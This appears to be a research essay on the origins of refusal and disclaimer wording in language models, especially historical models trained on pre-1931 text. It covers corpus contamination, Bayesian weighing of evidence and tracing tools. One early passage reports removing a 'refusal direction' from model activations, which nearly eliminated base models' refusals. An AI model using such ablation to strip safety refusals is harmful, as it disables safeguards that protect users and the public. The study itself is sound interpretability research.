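*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to refuse only in post-training, as many researchers had assumed. Three base models were each given 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of test prompts: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

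On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests, and the chat versions of the same models refused 90 percent. Both groups refused only 3 percent of harmless requests. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier paper by Qi and colleagues had already included refusals from two base models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B.

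The models had no chat training, but their prompts were laid out as chats. Qwen's base model received the same template as its chat version. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given its own template, so the team added colons and changed the reply label from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA 1, the team put the request between the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT" and left out the usual opening description of a helpful, polite AI assistant, because the base model might have imitated it. These tests don't show how often a base model refuses when it is continuing a novel.

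A team member later tried Pythia 12B, an older open model, and reported the result in the discussion below the post. With only the two labels in the prompt, Pythia refused 13 percent of the harmful requests. When the prompt also contained the description of a polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them. Since the model was the same, the prompt alone accounts for the difference.

Many of Pythia's refusals were what the team calls "incompetent refusals", in which a model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. LLaMA 1 also produced these when the team altered its internal activity to make it refuse more.

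To make such alterations, the team first averaged each model's internal activity over 32 harmful instructions and over 32 harmless ones. The difference between the averages gave them a "refusal direction", $\hat r$, which they scaled to length 1. They could then remove that direction from any activity vector $c$:

$$c' = c - (c \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

In Qwen and Gemma, removing the refusal direction from the base models almost eliminated their refusals. Adding it made them refuse more than 88 percent of the harmful requests, even when the direction came from the chat version. Kissane and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthened a mechanism these two models already had. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction did not stop the base model's refusals, so post-training may have changed that model more deeply.

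Qwen and Gemma often worded their refusals much as a chat model would. LLaMA 1, whose web text came from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, gave short, blunt refusals, while its chat version gave long, moralistic explanations. This suggests that a base model takes the wording of its refusals from its corpus. However, LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so its bluntness may only reflect that weakness.

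### Explanations for the refusals

Chat transcripts are an obvious possible source of the refusals. People have posted ChatGPT's replies online since late 2022, and later collections of web text include them. This could explain the refusals by Qwen and Gemma, but it can't easily explain those by LLaMA 1 or Pythia, which were both trained on text from before ChatGPT. A reader of the post searched the Pile, Pythia's training text, for similar refusals and found none.

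Developers may also have changed the pretraining data themselves. Other readers pointed out that Google had filtered Gemma 2's data to reduce unsafe text, and that Alibaba had added instruction data and model-written text to the pretraining of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5. They suspected that Alibaba had done something similar with Qwen 1.5. A filter that removes harmful answers could raise the rate of refusals without adding any, because refusals would make up a larger share of the remaining replies.

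A third explanation is the role given to the speaker. A base model predicts what is likely to follow the label "assistant", and an assistant who receives a criminal request may well decline it. One reader remarked that the model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". The Pythia result fits this explanation, because describing the speaker as a polite AI assistant was enough to make every reply a refusal.

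Finally, one team member guessed that "Sorry, I can't help with that" is common online because people often don't know the answer to a question. This would explain the incompetent refusals, but not why the models refused so few harmless requests. The team did not test these explanations against one another, and more than one could be true.

Only some explanations for a model's refusals could apply to a corpus that ends in 1930. Authentic text from that period contains no chat transcripts, so they could get in only through a misdated web page or text written by a modern model. Synthetic instruction data would be there only if the builders had added it. A filter for offensive content is a more plausible explanation. It could make refusals more frequent in an old corpus, but their wording would still be old.

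A historical model can write in the role of an assistant and say it can't do something without any contamination in its training data. In 1930, an "assistant" was usually someone who served in a shop, worked in a laboratory or helped a more senior colleague. Suppose a base model trained on a clean corpus receives a request for arsenic, followed by the label "Assistant". It might continue with a scene at a chemist's: "I'm sorry, sir, but I can't let you have that unless you sign the book." The reply answers a request and opens with an apology and a first-person refusal. A keyword search would count it as an assistant-style refusal, although the speaker is a shop assistant rather than an AI.

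The phrase "As an AI" would be much harder to explain in this way. A consistent pattern of refusing dangerous requests for the sake of public safety would be too, since refusals in old letters and dialogues seldom follow that pattern.

### Refusals placed in pretraining data

Some developers now deliberately add refusals to pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then had a model turn pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines it. The assistant had to acknowledge the request, say that it could not fulfil it, explain why and, where appropriate, suggest an alternative. These are most of the parts of an ordinary chat refusal. The team published the dialogues as a dataset called RefuseWeb.

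For variety, the labels "User" and "Assistant" in the training data were systematically replaced with personal names or with roles such as "student" and "teacher". A base model trained on this data could therefore produce a chatbot-style refusal in a dialogue between a teacher and a student, even without a chat template.

Maini and colleagues combined RefuseWeb with filtering, rewritten web pages, moral lessons and tags that mark harmful passages. Together, these measures reduced the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful content from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. That result doesn't show how much the refusals contributed, but the existence of the dataset means that assistant-style wording need not come from post-training.

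Nobody building a historical model would knowingly mix RefuseWeb into books from before 1931. But if the builders added synthetic dialogues written by a modern model that declined some of the requests, its refusals would become pretraining data in the same way.

### Comments left by machine transcription

Transcription is a more likely way for modern text to enter a historical corpus, because builders need it to turn page images into words. Levine and colleagues found that modern recognition systems can insert modern facts, and they are now developing their own "vintage" system. Inserted refusals, apologies and comments to the user would be a different problem, and the evidence for them is uneven.

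*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 transcription systems on pages of modern web text in English, Chinese and Korean. It classes outputs that begin with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as failures, but does not count them separately. On the English pages, the systems produced 60 failures in 30,000 attempts, so refusals made up at most 0.2 percent of outputs. One system, which mostly failed by repeating itself, produced 48 of the 60. Safety-trained models could refuse more often when transcribing old newspapers full of racial abuse.

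In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) compared 17 systems on more sensitive historical material, 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. They describe four recurring kinds of error, none of which is a refusal or an apology. Where part of a page was unreadable, most of the models they show invented plausible words, although the prompt told them to mark such places as illegible. Some also added names to lists of people. But the prompt also told the models "Do not explain" and "Do not summarize", which may have suppressed comments.

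Levchenko (2025), in *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, tested 11 models on 1,030 pages from Russian books of 1750 to 1800 and did not report refusals either. The models often modernised the spelling. Some also made it too old by inserting letters that Peter the Great's reform had abolished decades before the books appeared.

None of these three studies reports a refusal or apology in the transcription of a historical document. The insertions they report are harder to notice, because an extra name in a list has the same form as the genuine ones. If a model inserted a caution while transcribing a household manual, it might likewise write it in the manual's style.

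Comments to the user are much better documented at the next step, when builders ask a language model to correct errors made by older recognition software. In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025), Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues had several models correct eighteenth-century English books and pamphlets. The Llama models "very systematically" added explanations. A typical output began with "Here is the corrected text" and ended with a list introduced by "I corrected the following errors".

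The table shows the percentage by which each model reduced the number of wrong characters, with these additions removed and with them left in. A negative number means the text became worse. The last column shows how many percentage points lower the reduction was with the additions left in.

| Model | Additions removed | Additions left in | Cost of the additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.7 | −53.6 | 92.3 |
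| Llama 3 8B | 7.3 | −74.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | −57.4 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 58.1 | 53.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35.6 | 35.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.2 | 28.1 | 0.1 |

The choice of model matters, since the Gemma models added almost nothing. According to *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), smaller models are the most likely to add text because they follow the correction instructions less well. These are also the models a builder with a small budget and a large corpus would want to use.

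Kanerva and colleagues removed the model's added comments by aligning each output with the original text and keeping only what lay between the first and last matching characters. This deletes a comment at either end but not one in the middle. They worked on pieces of about 200 words. If a builder corrected a 100,000-word novel in such pieces and joined them without cleaning, the resulting text could contain 500 opening remarks and 500 lists of corrections. These comments would be spread through the book, as scanning marks are, even though a chat model had written each one at the beginning or end of a reply.

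Even if a language model rarely inserts comments when correcting text, a large corpus can contain many of them. In *ChroniclingAmericaQA*, Piryani, Mozafari and Jatowt (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct American newspapers from 1800 to 1920. They found comments in 433 of 163,021 corrected paragraphs, about one in 376, and removed 96 different phrasings. At that rate, correcting a corpus of 54 billion tokens, the size of the one behind TypewriterLM, in 250-word paragraphs would add over 400,000 comments. If they were left in, a model trained on the corpus could easily learn phrases that occurred so often.

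Piryani and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to reply "Not able to correct" when it could not repair a paragraph. They discarded 42,599 uncorrected paragraphs, about a fifth of the total. This stock reply is the closest thing to a refusal in any of these historical projects, but the researchers wrote it themselves. It contains no "I" or "you", so a copy left in the corpus would have looked more like an editor's note than a chatbot's refusal.

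*Historical Ink* (2024) used a language model to correct nineteenth-century Latin American newspapers, and some articles triggered the content filter of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. If a program saved the platform's error message in place of the article, the corpus would contain a modern notice with a nineteenth-century date.

### Editorial wording from post-training

The comments that GPT-3.5 added could also lead a reader to the opposite mistake, taking a chat model's output for an editor's note. One reads, "Errors in the given text have been corrected. Here is the corrected text:". It comes before a text, describes changes made to it and mentions neither a speaker nor a reader. A volunteer at Distributed Proofreaders might have written much the same in a transcriber's note, but this comment came from a chat model reporting that it had carried out an instruction, a habit that models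 usually acquire in post-training.

Llama commented, "I corrected the following errors". The other model had a similar task and put its comment in a similar place, but did not use the first person. A reader relying on grammatical person would assign the two comments to different sources.

These editorial comments are not disclaimers, because they don't warn readers or distance anyone from the content. The best evidence for cautions again comes from Maini and colleagues. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite potentially harmful web pages and told it to put "explicit disclaimers or contextual statements" before sensitive ideas. The model was presumably the instruction-tuned version, since it had to follow detailed instructions. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has more than 100 billion tokens. That figure covers all the text, not just the disclaimers, but it shows that developers can produce text with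 editorial cautions on a very large scale.

A chat model can also write a disclaimer because someone asks for one. If a user requests a foreword to a reissued colonial memoir, the model might begin, "This memoir reflects attitudes that were widespread when its author served in India." This sentence is purely editorial in form. The model may have learned the genre from books, but it wrote the foreword because post-training taught it to follow requests. If the user had asked for "a note warning modern readers about outdated attitudes", even the most suspicious words could have come from the prompt. An output quoted without its prompt is therefore poor evidence that the corpus contained a modern preface.

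Editorial wording could reach a historical model through both stages of training. If a modern editor's preface had survived in TypewriterLM's corpus, it could have served as a source passage for the post-training replies. The vocabulary check would have accepted the editor's words because they were in the passage. Any disclaimer in the preface could then have appeared in the training data twice, first as part of a book and then as a reply to a user. Luo and colleagues report no such case.

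### What the form depends on

Maini and colleagues wrote 12 prompts for rewriting web pages in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. The model rewrote one page, about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, as a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent calls lynching "a very painful part of our history". The parent speaks gently, uses "you" and "our", and answers a question. In a lecture on the same postcard, the caution would probably be impersonal and come before the description. The same model would have written both, for the same dataset and the same stage of training.

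The form of a passage depends on the kind of text the model is imitating. A base model continuing a dialogue with an assistant can apologize and refuse, and a chat model writing a foreword can sound like a publisher. Form still often indicates the stage of training a passage comes from, because post-training data consists mostly of replies to users, while printed notices appear mostly in pretraining data.

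The form of a passage is likely to match its source most closely in a historical model whose builders used conventional character recognition, added no synthetic text to the corpus and kept book passages out of the post-training data. Each departure from these practices makes the form less informative. If a base model trained on Victorian newspapers produced "Here is the corrected text", the first thing to check would be how its builders corrected their scans.

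## How much the three features prove

Editorial disclaimers and assistant-style refusals don't always take the form readers expect, so register, position and grammatical person can only make one explanation more probable than the other. Courts have a similar problem with blood and DNA evidence, and the method forensic scientists use to weigh that evidence also works for a phrase of uncertain origin.

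### The odds calculation

Let $A$ be the explanation that a passage's wording came from apparatus in the pretraining corpus, and $T$ the explanation that it came from post-training. Let $E$ be a piece of evidence, such as the passage being in the third person. Bayes' rule, in the odds form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), is

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(T \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid T)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(T)}$$

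The last fraction is the prior odds, which is how many times more probable apparatus was than post-training before anyone considered the evidence. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the wording came from apparatus than if it came from post-training. Their product is the posterior odds. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), a paper on identifying authors from their grammar, describes the forensic scientist as responsible for estimating the likelihood ratio.

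The figures in this example are all invented. Suppose 80 percent of modern-sounding passages from apparatus are in the third person, compared with 20 percent of those from post-training. The likelihood ratio for grammatical person is then 4. Suppose also that 63 percent of the apparatus passages are at the edge of a document, compared with 21 percent of the post-training passages, and that 60 percent are worded like a notice, compared with 30 percent. The likelihood ratios for position and register are then 3 and 2.

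A reader who starts from even odds and finds all three features might multiply the ratios:

$$4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$$

At 24 to 1, the probability of apparatus is 96 percent, provided that apparatus and post-training are the only possibilities.

Both percentages in each pair matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a prosecutor who shows that only 3 percent of children who have not been abused make a certain rocking movement. If 3 percent of abused children also make it, the ratio is 1 and the movement is not evidence of abuse. For the same reason, a wording that is rare in old books is evidence of post-training only if it is more common in post-training text.

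### Features that come together

Multiplying the three ratios is valid only if the features are independent among passages from the same source. A prosecutor in Los Angeles ignored this condition at the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery. He had a mathematician multiply the assumed frequencies of six features of the robbers, including a man with a beard (1 in 10) and a man with a mustache (1 in 4). The product was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted the couple. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968 because features such as beards and mustaches may well occur together. The assumed frequencies also had no reliable basis.

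A legal notice combines features in the same way. A publisher who decides to print one will probably put it on the copyright page and write it impersonally, so its register, position and person all result from one decision. To allow for this, each ratio after the first has to take account of the features already counted. With $F_1$ for the third person, $F_2$ for edge position and $F_3$ for notice-like register, the combined ratio is

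$$\frac{P(F_1 \mid A)}{P(F_1 \mid T)} \times \frac{P(F_2 \mid F_1, A)}{P(F_2 \mid F_1, T)} \times \frac{P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2, A)}{P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2, T)}$$

The invented ratio of 3 for position could disappear entirely in this calculation. Suppose that 77 percent of third-person passages are at an edge and only 7 percent of other passages are, whichever source they come from. Apparatus has more third-person passages, so 63 percent of all its passages are at an edge, compared with 21 percent for post-training. But among third-person passages the figure is 77 percent for both sources, and the ratio is 1. If register also adds nothing once person is known, the combined ratio is

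$$4 \times 1 \times 1 = 4$$

The odds are then 4 to 1, or 80 percent, for apparatus. The ratio could be lower than 4, because assistants' cautions are often impersonal and tend to come late in a reply. A reader who treated the end of a reply as an "edge" might be counting evidence for post-training as evidence for apparatus.

The difference between 24 and 4 matters most when the prior odds are not even. If builders had cleaned a corpus thoroughly, a reader might start with odds of 10 to 1 in favor of post-training. A ratio of 24 would change the odds to 2.4 to 1 in favor of apparatus, but a ratio of 4 would leave them at 2.5 to 1 in favor of post-training. For a base model, the prior probability of post-training is zero, and no feature of the text can raise it.

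When the prior is uncertain, one can try a range of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for a paternity case in which the genetic match had a ratio of 1,121. The probability of paternity was above 90 percent for any prior above about 0.8 percent. With a ratio of 24, the prior would have to be 27 percent to reach the same level. With a ratio of 4, it would have to be 69 percent, so the reader would already have to be fairly confident of the answer.

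### Ratios from modern models

No published study appears to have measured these ratios on a historical model. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with its modern twin on knowledge, language understanding, numeracy and programming, but not on features of this kind. The closest work, *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), traces what small modern models write about their own nature and consciousness. It mainly uses the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose developers released intermediate versions of the model from its training.

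Šekrst counted phrases in the examples used for OLMo 2's instruction tuning and in Dolma, a web corpus similar to the model's pretraining text. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens. For passages of equal length drawn at random from the two collections, the ratio of a phrase's two rates would be the likelihood ratio for finding that phrase.

| Phrase | Pretraining | Instruction tuning | Ratio of the rates |
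|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.28 | 2,664 | About 9,500 to 1 for post-training |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.94 | 175 | 59 to 1 for post-training |
| "I don't have access" | 99.8 | 729 | 7 to 1 for post-training |
| "I don't have time" | 366 | 106 | 3.5 to 1 for pretraining |

Three of these phrases begin with the same three words, so they share a grammatical person, but one of them favors pretraining. The first person therefore has no single likelihood ratio, and its weight depends on what the speaker is saying.

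The rates also don't reflect the difference in size between the two datasets. Dolma has 2.6 trillion tokens and the tuning examples only about 0.65 billion, so Dolma contains roughly 7,700 copies of "I don't have feelings" and the examples about 114. Šekrst had expected the base model to pick up the usual chatbot denials from web text, but it did not in four trillion tokens of pretraining. The much smaller set of examples had a large effect because it put such phrases in the assistant's turn. Rates are therefore a better guide than totals for chat replies, though the tuning rates are less relevant when a model is continuing a novel.

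### What the prompt changes

All the probabilities in the calculation depend on the prompt. The invented ratio of 3 for position assumes that the model is continuing a document, where a disclaimer beside a title page is some evidence of a printed source. A chat reply has no title page, so the ratio would fall close to 1.

The prompt also affects grammatical person, because any kind of model tends to answer a question addressed to "you" with "I". The next table compares tuned models with their base versions. The first row is calculated from the averages for three models in *Base LLMs refuse too*, and the others from Šekrst's results for OLMo 2.

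| Output | Tuned | Base | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmful request laid out as a chat | 90% | 48% | 1.9 |
| Denies having an inner life when asked directly | 58.8% | 41.2% | 1.4 |
| Refers to itself as an AI in the first person, with the chat template for the tuned model | 33.8% | 1.8% | 19 |
| The same, without the chat template | 5.2% | 1.8% | 2.9 |

A denial in answer to a direct question is very weak evidence of post-training, since the base model often gave one too. A first-person reference to being an AI is much stronger evidence, but removing the chat template reduced the ratio from 19 to about 3, even though the model's training was the same.

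The kind of document in the prompt matters too. Šekrst found 765 first-person AI statements in the base model's output at various points in its training, and 74 percent of them came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. The base model could write a chatbot's lines, but it seldom did when asked a question without a story. In an extreme case, the base model Pythia refused every harmful request when the prompt described a polite AI assistant, so the ratio for a refusal under that prompt can't be higher than 1, however often a tuned model refuses.

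These comparisons measure how strongly an output suggests that a model has had post-training, but they don't show where a tuned model got the words in a particular reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes the source of a trace from the activity that left it. A DNA match may show whose blood was at a scene without showing how it got there. Likewise, post-training can bring out wording that a model learned from its corpus, so the hypotheses $A$ and $T$ must concern only the source of the wording. Otherwise, both could be true.

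### More than two explanations

Odds between two explanations don't give the probability of either one if there are others. In the British case of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a comparison of murder with natural causes could not settle the probability of murder, because the children could have died in other ways. A modern-sounding passage has at least four possible sources, so the probability of any source $S_i$ is

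$$P(S_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S_i)\,P(S_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid S_j)\,P(S_j)}$$

Suppose a model answers a request with a first-person refusal, and all four sources were equally probable beforehand. Suppose also that 30 percent of passages from post-training take this form, compared with 10 percent of those from assistant-written text in the corpus, 10 percent of those from period prose and 0.1 percent of those from apparatus. These figures are again invented.

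Across all four sources, the probability that the refusal came from post-training is only 60 percent. Assistant-written text and period prose have 20 percent each, and editorial apparatus, such as a publisher's notice, has 0.2 percent. Post-training is therefore 300 times as probable as apparatus, which practically rules out a publisher's notice but doesn't establish post-training. In a base model, which has had no post-training, the same refusal would be equally likely to come from assistant-written text or period prose.

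Replacing the invented 10 percent for period prose would require a baseline from period documents of the kind the model was continuing. The figure for assistant-written text depends on how the builders transcribed and corrected their scans. A disclaimer or refusal may also come from outside the model, like the warning on talkie's website. When Li and colleagues sent harmful requests to commercial and open models, 2 percent of the attempts returned an error showing that a safety filter had blocked the request.

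### Genre mistaken for authorship

Researchers who identify authors by their style have long had to separate the author's habits from those of the genre. The Gender Genie, a website from 2003, guessed a writer's gender from the frequency of common words, counting personal pronouns as signs of a woman and words such as "the" as signs of a man. *Gender and genre variation in weblogs* (Herring and Paolillo, 2006) tested the idea on 127 blog entries by men and women, about half of them diary entries and half "filters", which comment on outside events.

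Diary entries used "I" and "my" much more than filter entries did, but within each genre men and women differed very little. When Herring and Paolillo put 66 of the entries through the Gender Genie, it identified the author's gender correctly 45.5 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Its "female" and "male" scores matched diary and filter entries 61 percent of the time. Earlier research had found that women wrote more diary blogs and men wrote nearly all the filters, so in an unbalanced sample, a difference between genres could easily look like a difference between men and women.

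When used to infer a model's training, grammatical person has the same weakness. "I" indicates a reply and the third person indicates a notice, but the genre is only indirect evidence of the source.

Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, showed how badly such a confusion can mislead a classifier. They trained classifiers to tell two fan fiction writers apart, using samples from a different fictional universe for each writer. One classifier, which used three-character strings of text, identified the writers perfectly in new stories from the same universes. When the writers swapped universes, its accuracy fell to 44.6 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the team replaced less common words with asterisks, another classifier lost only about 7 percentage points in the swap, so some of each writer's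 style did survive it.

A person who learned to separate the two sources by comparing printed prefaces with chat replies might fail in the same way on a chatbot's foreword or a base model's dialogue. An experiment described in *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) gives some reason for optimism. In it, 21 students each wrote on six topics in six genres, and a program identified the writer 94 percent of the time on a new topic and 82 percent of the time in a new genre, compared with about 5 percent for guessing. But Bischoff and colleagues note that about 500 words is often considered the minimum for measuring style, and the Wilder notice is far shorter.

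### Combinations of features

The table gives rough judgments, not measurements, of how strongly some common combinations of features favor one source of wording over its main rival. "Weak" means a likelihood ratio of up to about 3, "moderate" means 3 to 10, and "strong" means more than 10. The model has had both stages of training unless the table specifies a base model.

| Person and register | Position and prompt | Source favored | Strength | Main rival |
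|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third person, commenting on an edition's language | Beside a title page or copyright line in a continued document | Apparatus | Moderate | Period notice |
| "You", setting conditions for using a digital file | Anywhere in a continued document | Apparatus | Strong | Post-training |
| Third person, commenting on an edition's language | Chat reply to a question about something else | Apparatus | Weak | Post-training |
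| Third person, commenting on an edition's language | Chat reply to a request for a foreword | Undetermined | None | Not applicable |
| Impersonal safety caution | End of a chat reply | Post-training | Weak | Period household manual |
| "I", refusing because of harm to the public | Start of a chat reply | Post-training | Moderate | Assistant-written text in the corpus |
| "I", refusing because of money or a prior engagement | Start of a chat reply | Period prose | Moderate | Modern post-training examples |
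| "I", apologizing and refusing without a reason | After a speaker's label, base model | Period prose | Weak | Assistant-written text in the corpus |
| "As an AI language model" | Chat reply | Post-training | Strong | Assistant-written text in the corpus |
| "As an AI language model" | Anywhere, base model | Assistant-written text in the corpus | Moderate | Misdated modern page |
| "Here is the corrected text", with no "I" | Middle of a continued document | Assistant-written text in the corpus | Moderate | Transcriber's note |
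| "Some argue, while others", with no "I" or "you" | Either kind of prompt | Undetermined | None | Not applicable |

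## Tests that trace a phrase to its source

Many of the judgments in the last table are weak because they rest only on a passage's wording and position. Someone with access to a model's weights or training text can test where the wording came from. The tests range from a keyword search, which takes seconds, to pretraining the model again.

### Searching the training data

A corpus search needs the pretraining text, the tuning data or ideally both. It has four steps:

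1. Search each dataset separately for the exact phrase.
2. Search for close variants, including changes of grammatical person, older spellings and likely errors of character recognition.
3. Read the text around each match and work out when someone wrote it, which may be long after the date of the volume.
4. Divide the number of matches by the size of the dataset, so as to compare rates instead of totals.

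If the phrase came from editorial apparatus, matches for it should be in modern introductions, notices or licences, and if it came from post-training examples, in the assistant's replies. Matches in the historical text itself suggest period prose. But a judge's preferences leave no text to find, so searching talkie's tuning examples might not explain its listicles.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaked facts this way. Asked about Czecho-Slovakia, TypewriterLM wrote that the country "was proclaimed a republic on November 27, 1918", five years after the model's cutoff. The team found a likely source in *Mineral resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model also gave information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the team matched its answer to the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

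Both leaks happened because the team filtered the Harvard volumes by their main catalogue date. For an ordinary book this is the year of printing, but for a serial it may be the year the series started, so volumes from 1918 or later could pass as much older ones. A modern editorial notice in a late volume of a journal could enter the data the same way.

These matches are good evidence of how later text entered the corpus, but weaker evidence that the model learned from those particular pages. The mineral report dates the declaration of the republic to October 18, while the model gave November 27, so the model either had another source or got the day wrong. Luo and colleagues call the volumes "potential" sources.

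The team had not yet traced a third answer, in which a tuned version of TypewriterLM stated that the International Labour Organization was established at a conference in Washington in 1919. The organization did hold its first conference there that year, so the answer is unlikely to be a lucky guess. Its source could be a passage with different wording, or it could be in the tuning data, since a misdated volume might have supplied one of the passages from which the team built its replies.

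### How OLMoTrace matches text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, automated this kind of search for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data. The system compares a model's reply with 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training, and takes about 4.5 seconds on average. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
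2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and chooses the lowest products, which favors long stretches and rare words.
3. It retrieves up to 10 documents containing each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
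5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, by how well their words match the prompt and reply.

The first step is fast because the system keeps a sorted index of the training text and can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. TypewriterLM's corpus is about 85 times smaller than OLMo's, so building a similar index for it should be practical.

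The second and third steps cause problems for stock refusals. "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that" consists of common words, so the system may discard it in favor of something rarer. If the system keeps the phrase, its random choice of documents reflects the total number of copies in each dataset. In Šekrst's counts, "I don't have feelings" was far more typical of the tuning examples, but about 86 percent of random draws of ten copies from the combined datasets would include none from those examples. Searching the two datasets separately is better.

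Small differences in wording also make a source harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested *OLMoTrace* on altered computer code. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival system on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Renamed variables had broken the passages into short pieces that many other files shared. Errors in character recognition could break up a library notice in the same way. A model trained on thousands of garbled copies may write the notice correctly, and then no single copy matches it for more than a few words at a time.

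A search by meaning can find such near-matches. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. One generated maths question differed from a training example mainly in its wrong answer options. The two scored 0.70 for similarity of spelling and 0.99 for meaning. The team estimates that matching by spelling misses at least nine-tenths of what a model reproduces from its tuning data.

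A search by meaning could miss the features that distinguish disclaimers from refusals, though. "Readers should not attempt this remedy" and "I can't advise you to attempt this remedy" mean nearly the same thing, but differ in person and register. The search is useful for collecting candidates, but someone then has to read them.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. The remaining tests use the model itself to look for causes.

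### Comparing checkpoints and prompts

A crossed comparison needs the weights of the base model and the tuned model, but not the training data. talkie-lm has released both sets of weights for talkie, and Luo and colleagues have released both for TypewriterLM. The tester writes each prompt both as the opening of a document and as a question in the chat template, then gives both versions to each model. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote which output then counts how often the phrase appears.

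The table shows what to expect if the wording came from each of the four sources.

| Source of the wording | Base model, continuation prompt | Base model, chat template | Tuned model, continuation prompt | Tuned model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparatus | Present near title pages, imprints and endings | Rare | Similar to the base model | Rare, unless post-training favored it |
| Post-training | Absent | Absent | Rare | Common |
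| Assistant-written text in the corpus | Present in text like the affected documents | Possible | Similar to the base model | Possible |
| Period prose | Present at about the period rate in suitable genres | Possible, as dialogue | Similar to the base model | Common if the tuning examples came from such books |

Suppose that a tester collects 1,000 outputs for each combination and counts two phrases. These counts are invented.

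| Phrase | Base, continuation | Base, chat | Tuned, continuation | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "modern readers may find" | 12 | 2 | 11 | 90 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 85 |

One can measure how much more post-training increased a phrase in chat than in continued documents by subtracting one change from the other:

$$D = (\text{tuned chat} - \text{base chat}) - (\text{tuned continuation} - \text{base continuation})$$

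$D$ is $(90 - 2) - (11 - 12) = 89$ for the first phrase and $(85 - 1) - (2 - 0) = 82$ for the second. Post-training made both phrases much more common in chat, by nearly the same amount.

In its continuations, the base model wrote "modern readers may find" 12 times before any post-training, so it must have learned the wording, or at least parts of it, from the corpus. Its builders should check the corpus for modern prefaces, as well as checking for a judge that scores cautions highly. The base model never wrote "I can't help with that" when continuing a document, which is consistent with the phrase coming from post-training, but with 1,000 outputs the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. The tester should also read the one output under the chat template that contains the phrase, because the speaker might be a shop assistant.

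The base model's chat results are the hardest to interpret. Talkie's base model has no chat template, according to *talkie-1930-13b-base (vLLM-servable repackage)*, a converted copy of its weights. The tester therefore has to borrow the tuned model's template. TypewriterLM's builders adjusted its vocabulary layers during tuning to handle the markers in its chat template. A base model that has never seen such markers may treat them as noise. Plain labels such as "Question" and "Answer" avoid this problem and are less likely than "Assistant" to suggest a role.

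A base model may also fail to produce a phrase because it can't keep to the question. Rosser and Lee encountered this with OLMo 3 7B in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. The model gave a usable answer only 14.5 percent of the time before instruction tuning, compared with 49 percent after a shortened version of the tuning. They therefore started the untuned model's reasoning with "Okay," and, separately, compared only the usable answers. Both adjustments brought its behavior closer to the tuned model's, but a clear gap in refusals remained, and adding "Okay," had no effect on them.

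In another check, they cut off a fully tuned model's replies just before a behavior appeared and had both models continue from the same point. Most of the behaviors were available before tuning, but refusing and telling users that their feelings were valid seemed to be newly taught. A tester could likewise cut off one of talkie's replies just before a caution and have the base model continue it. If the base model often supplied the caution, it must have had the wording already. The cut has to come early enough that the text before it doesn't make a caution almost inevitable.

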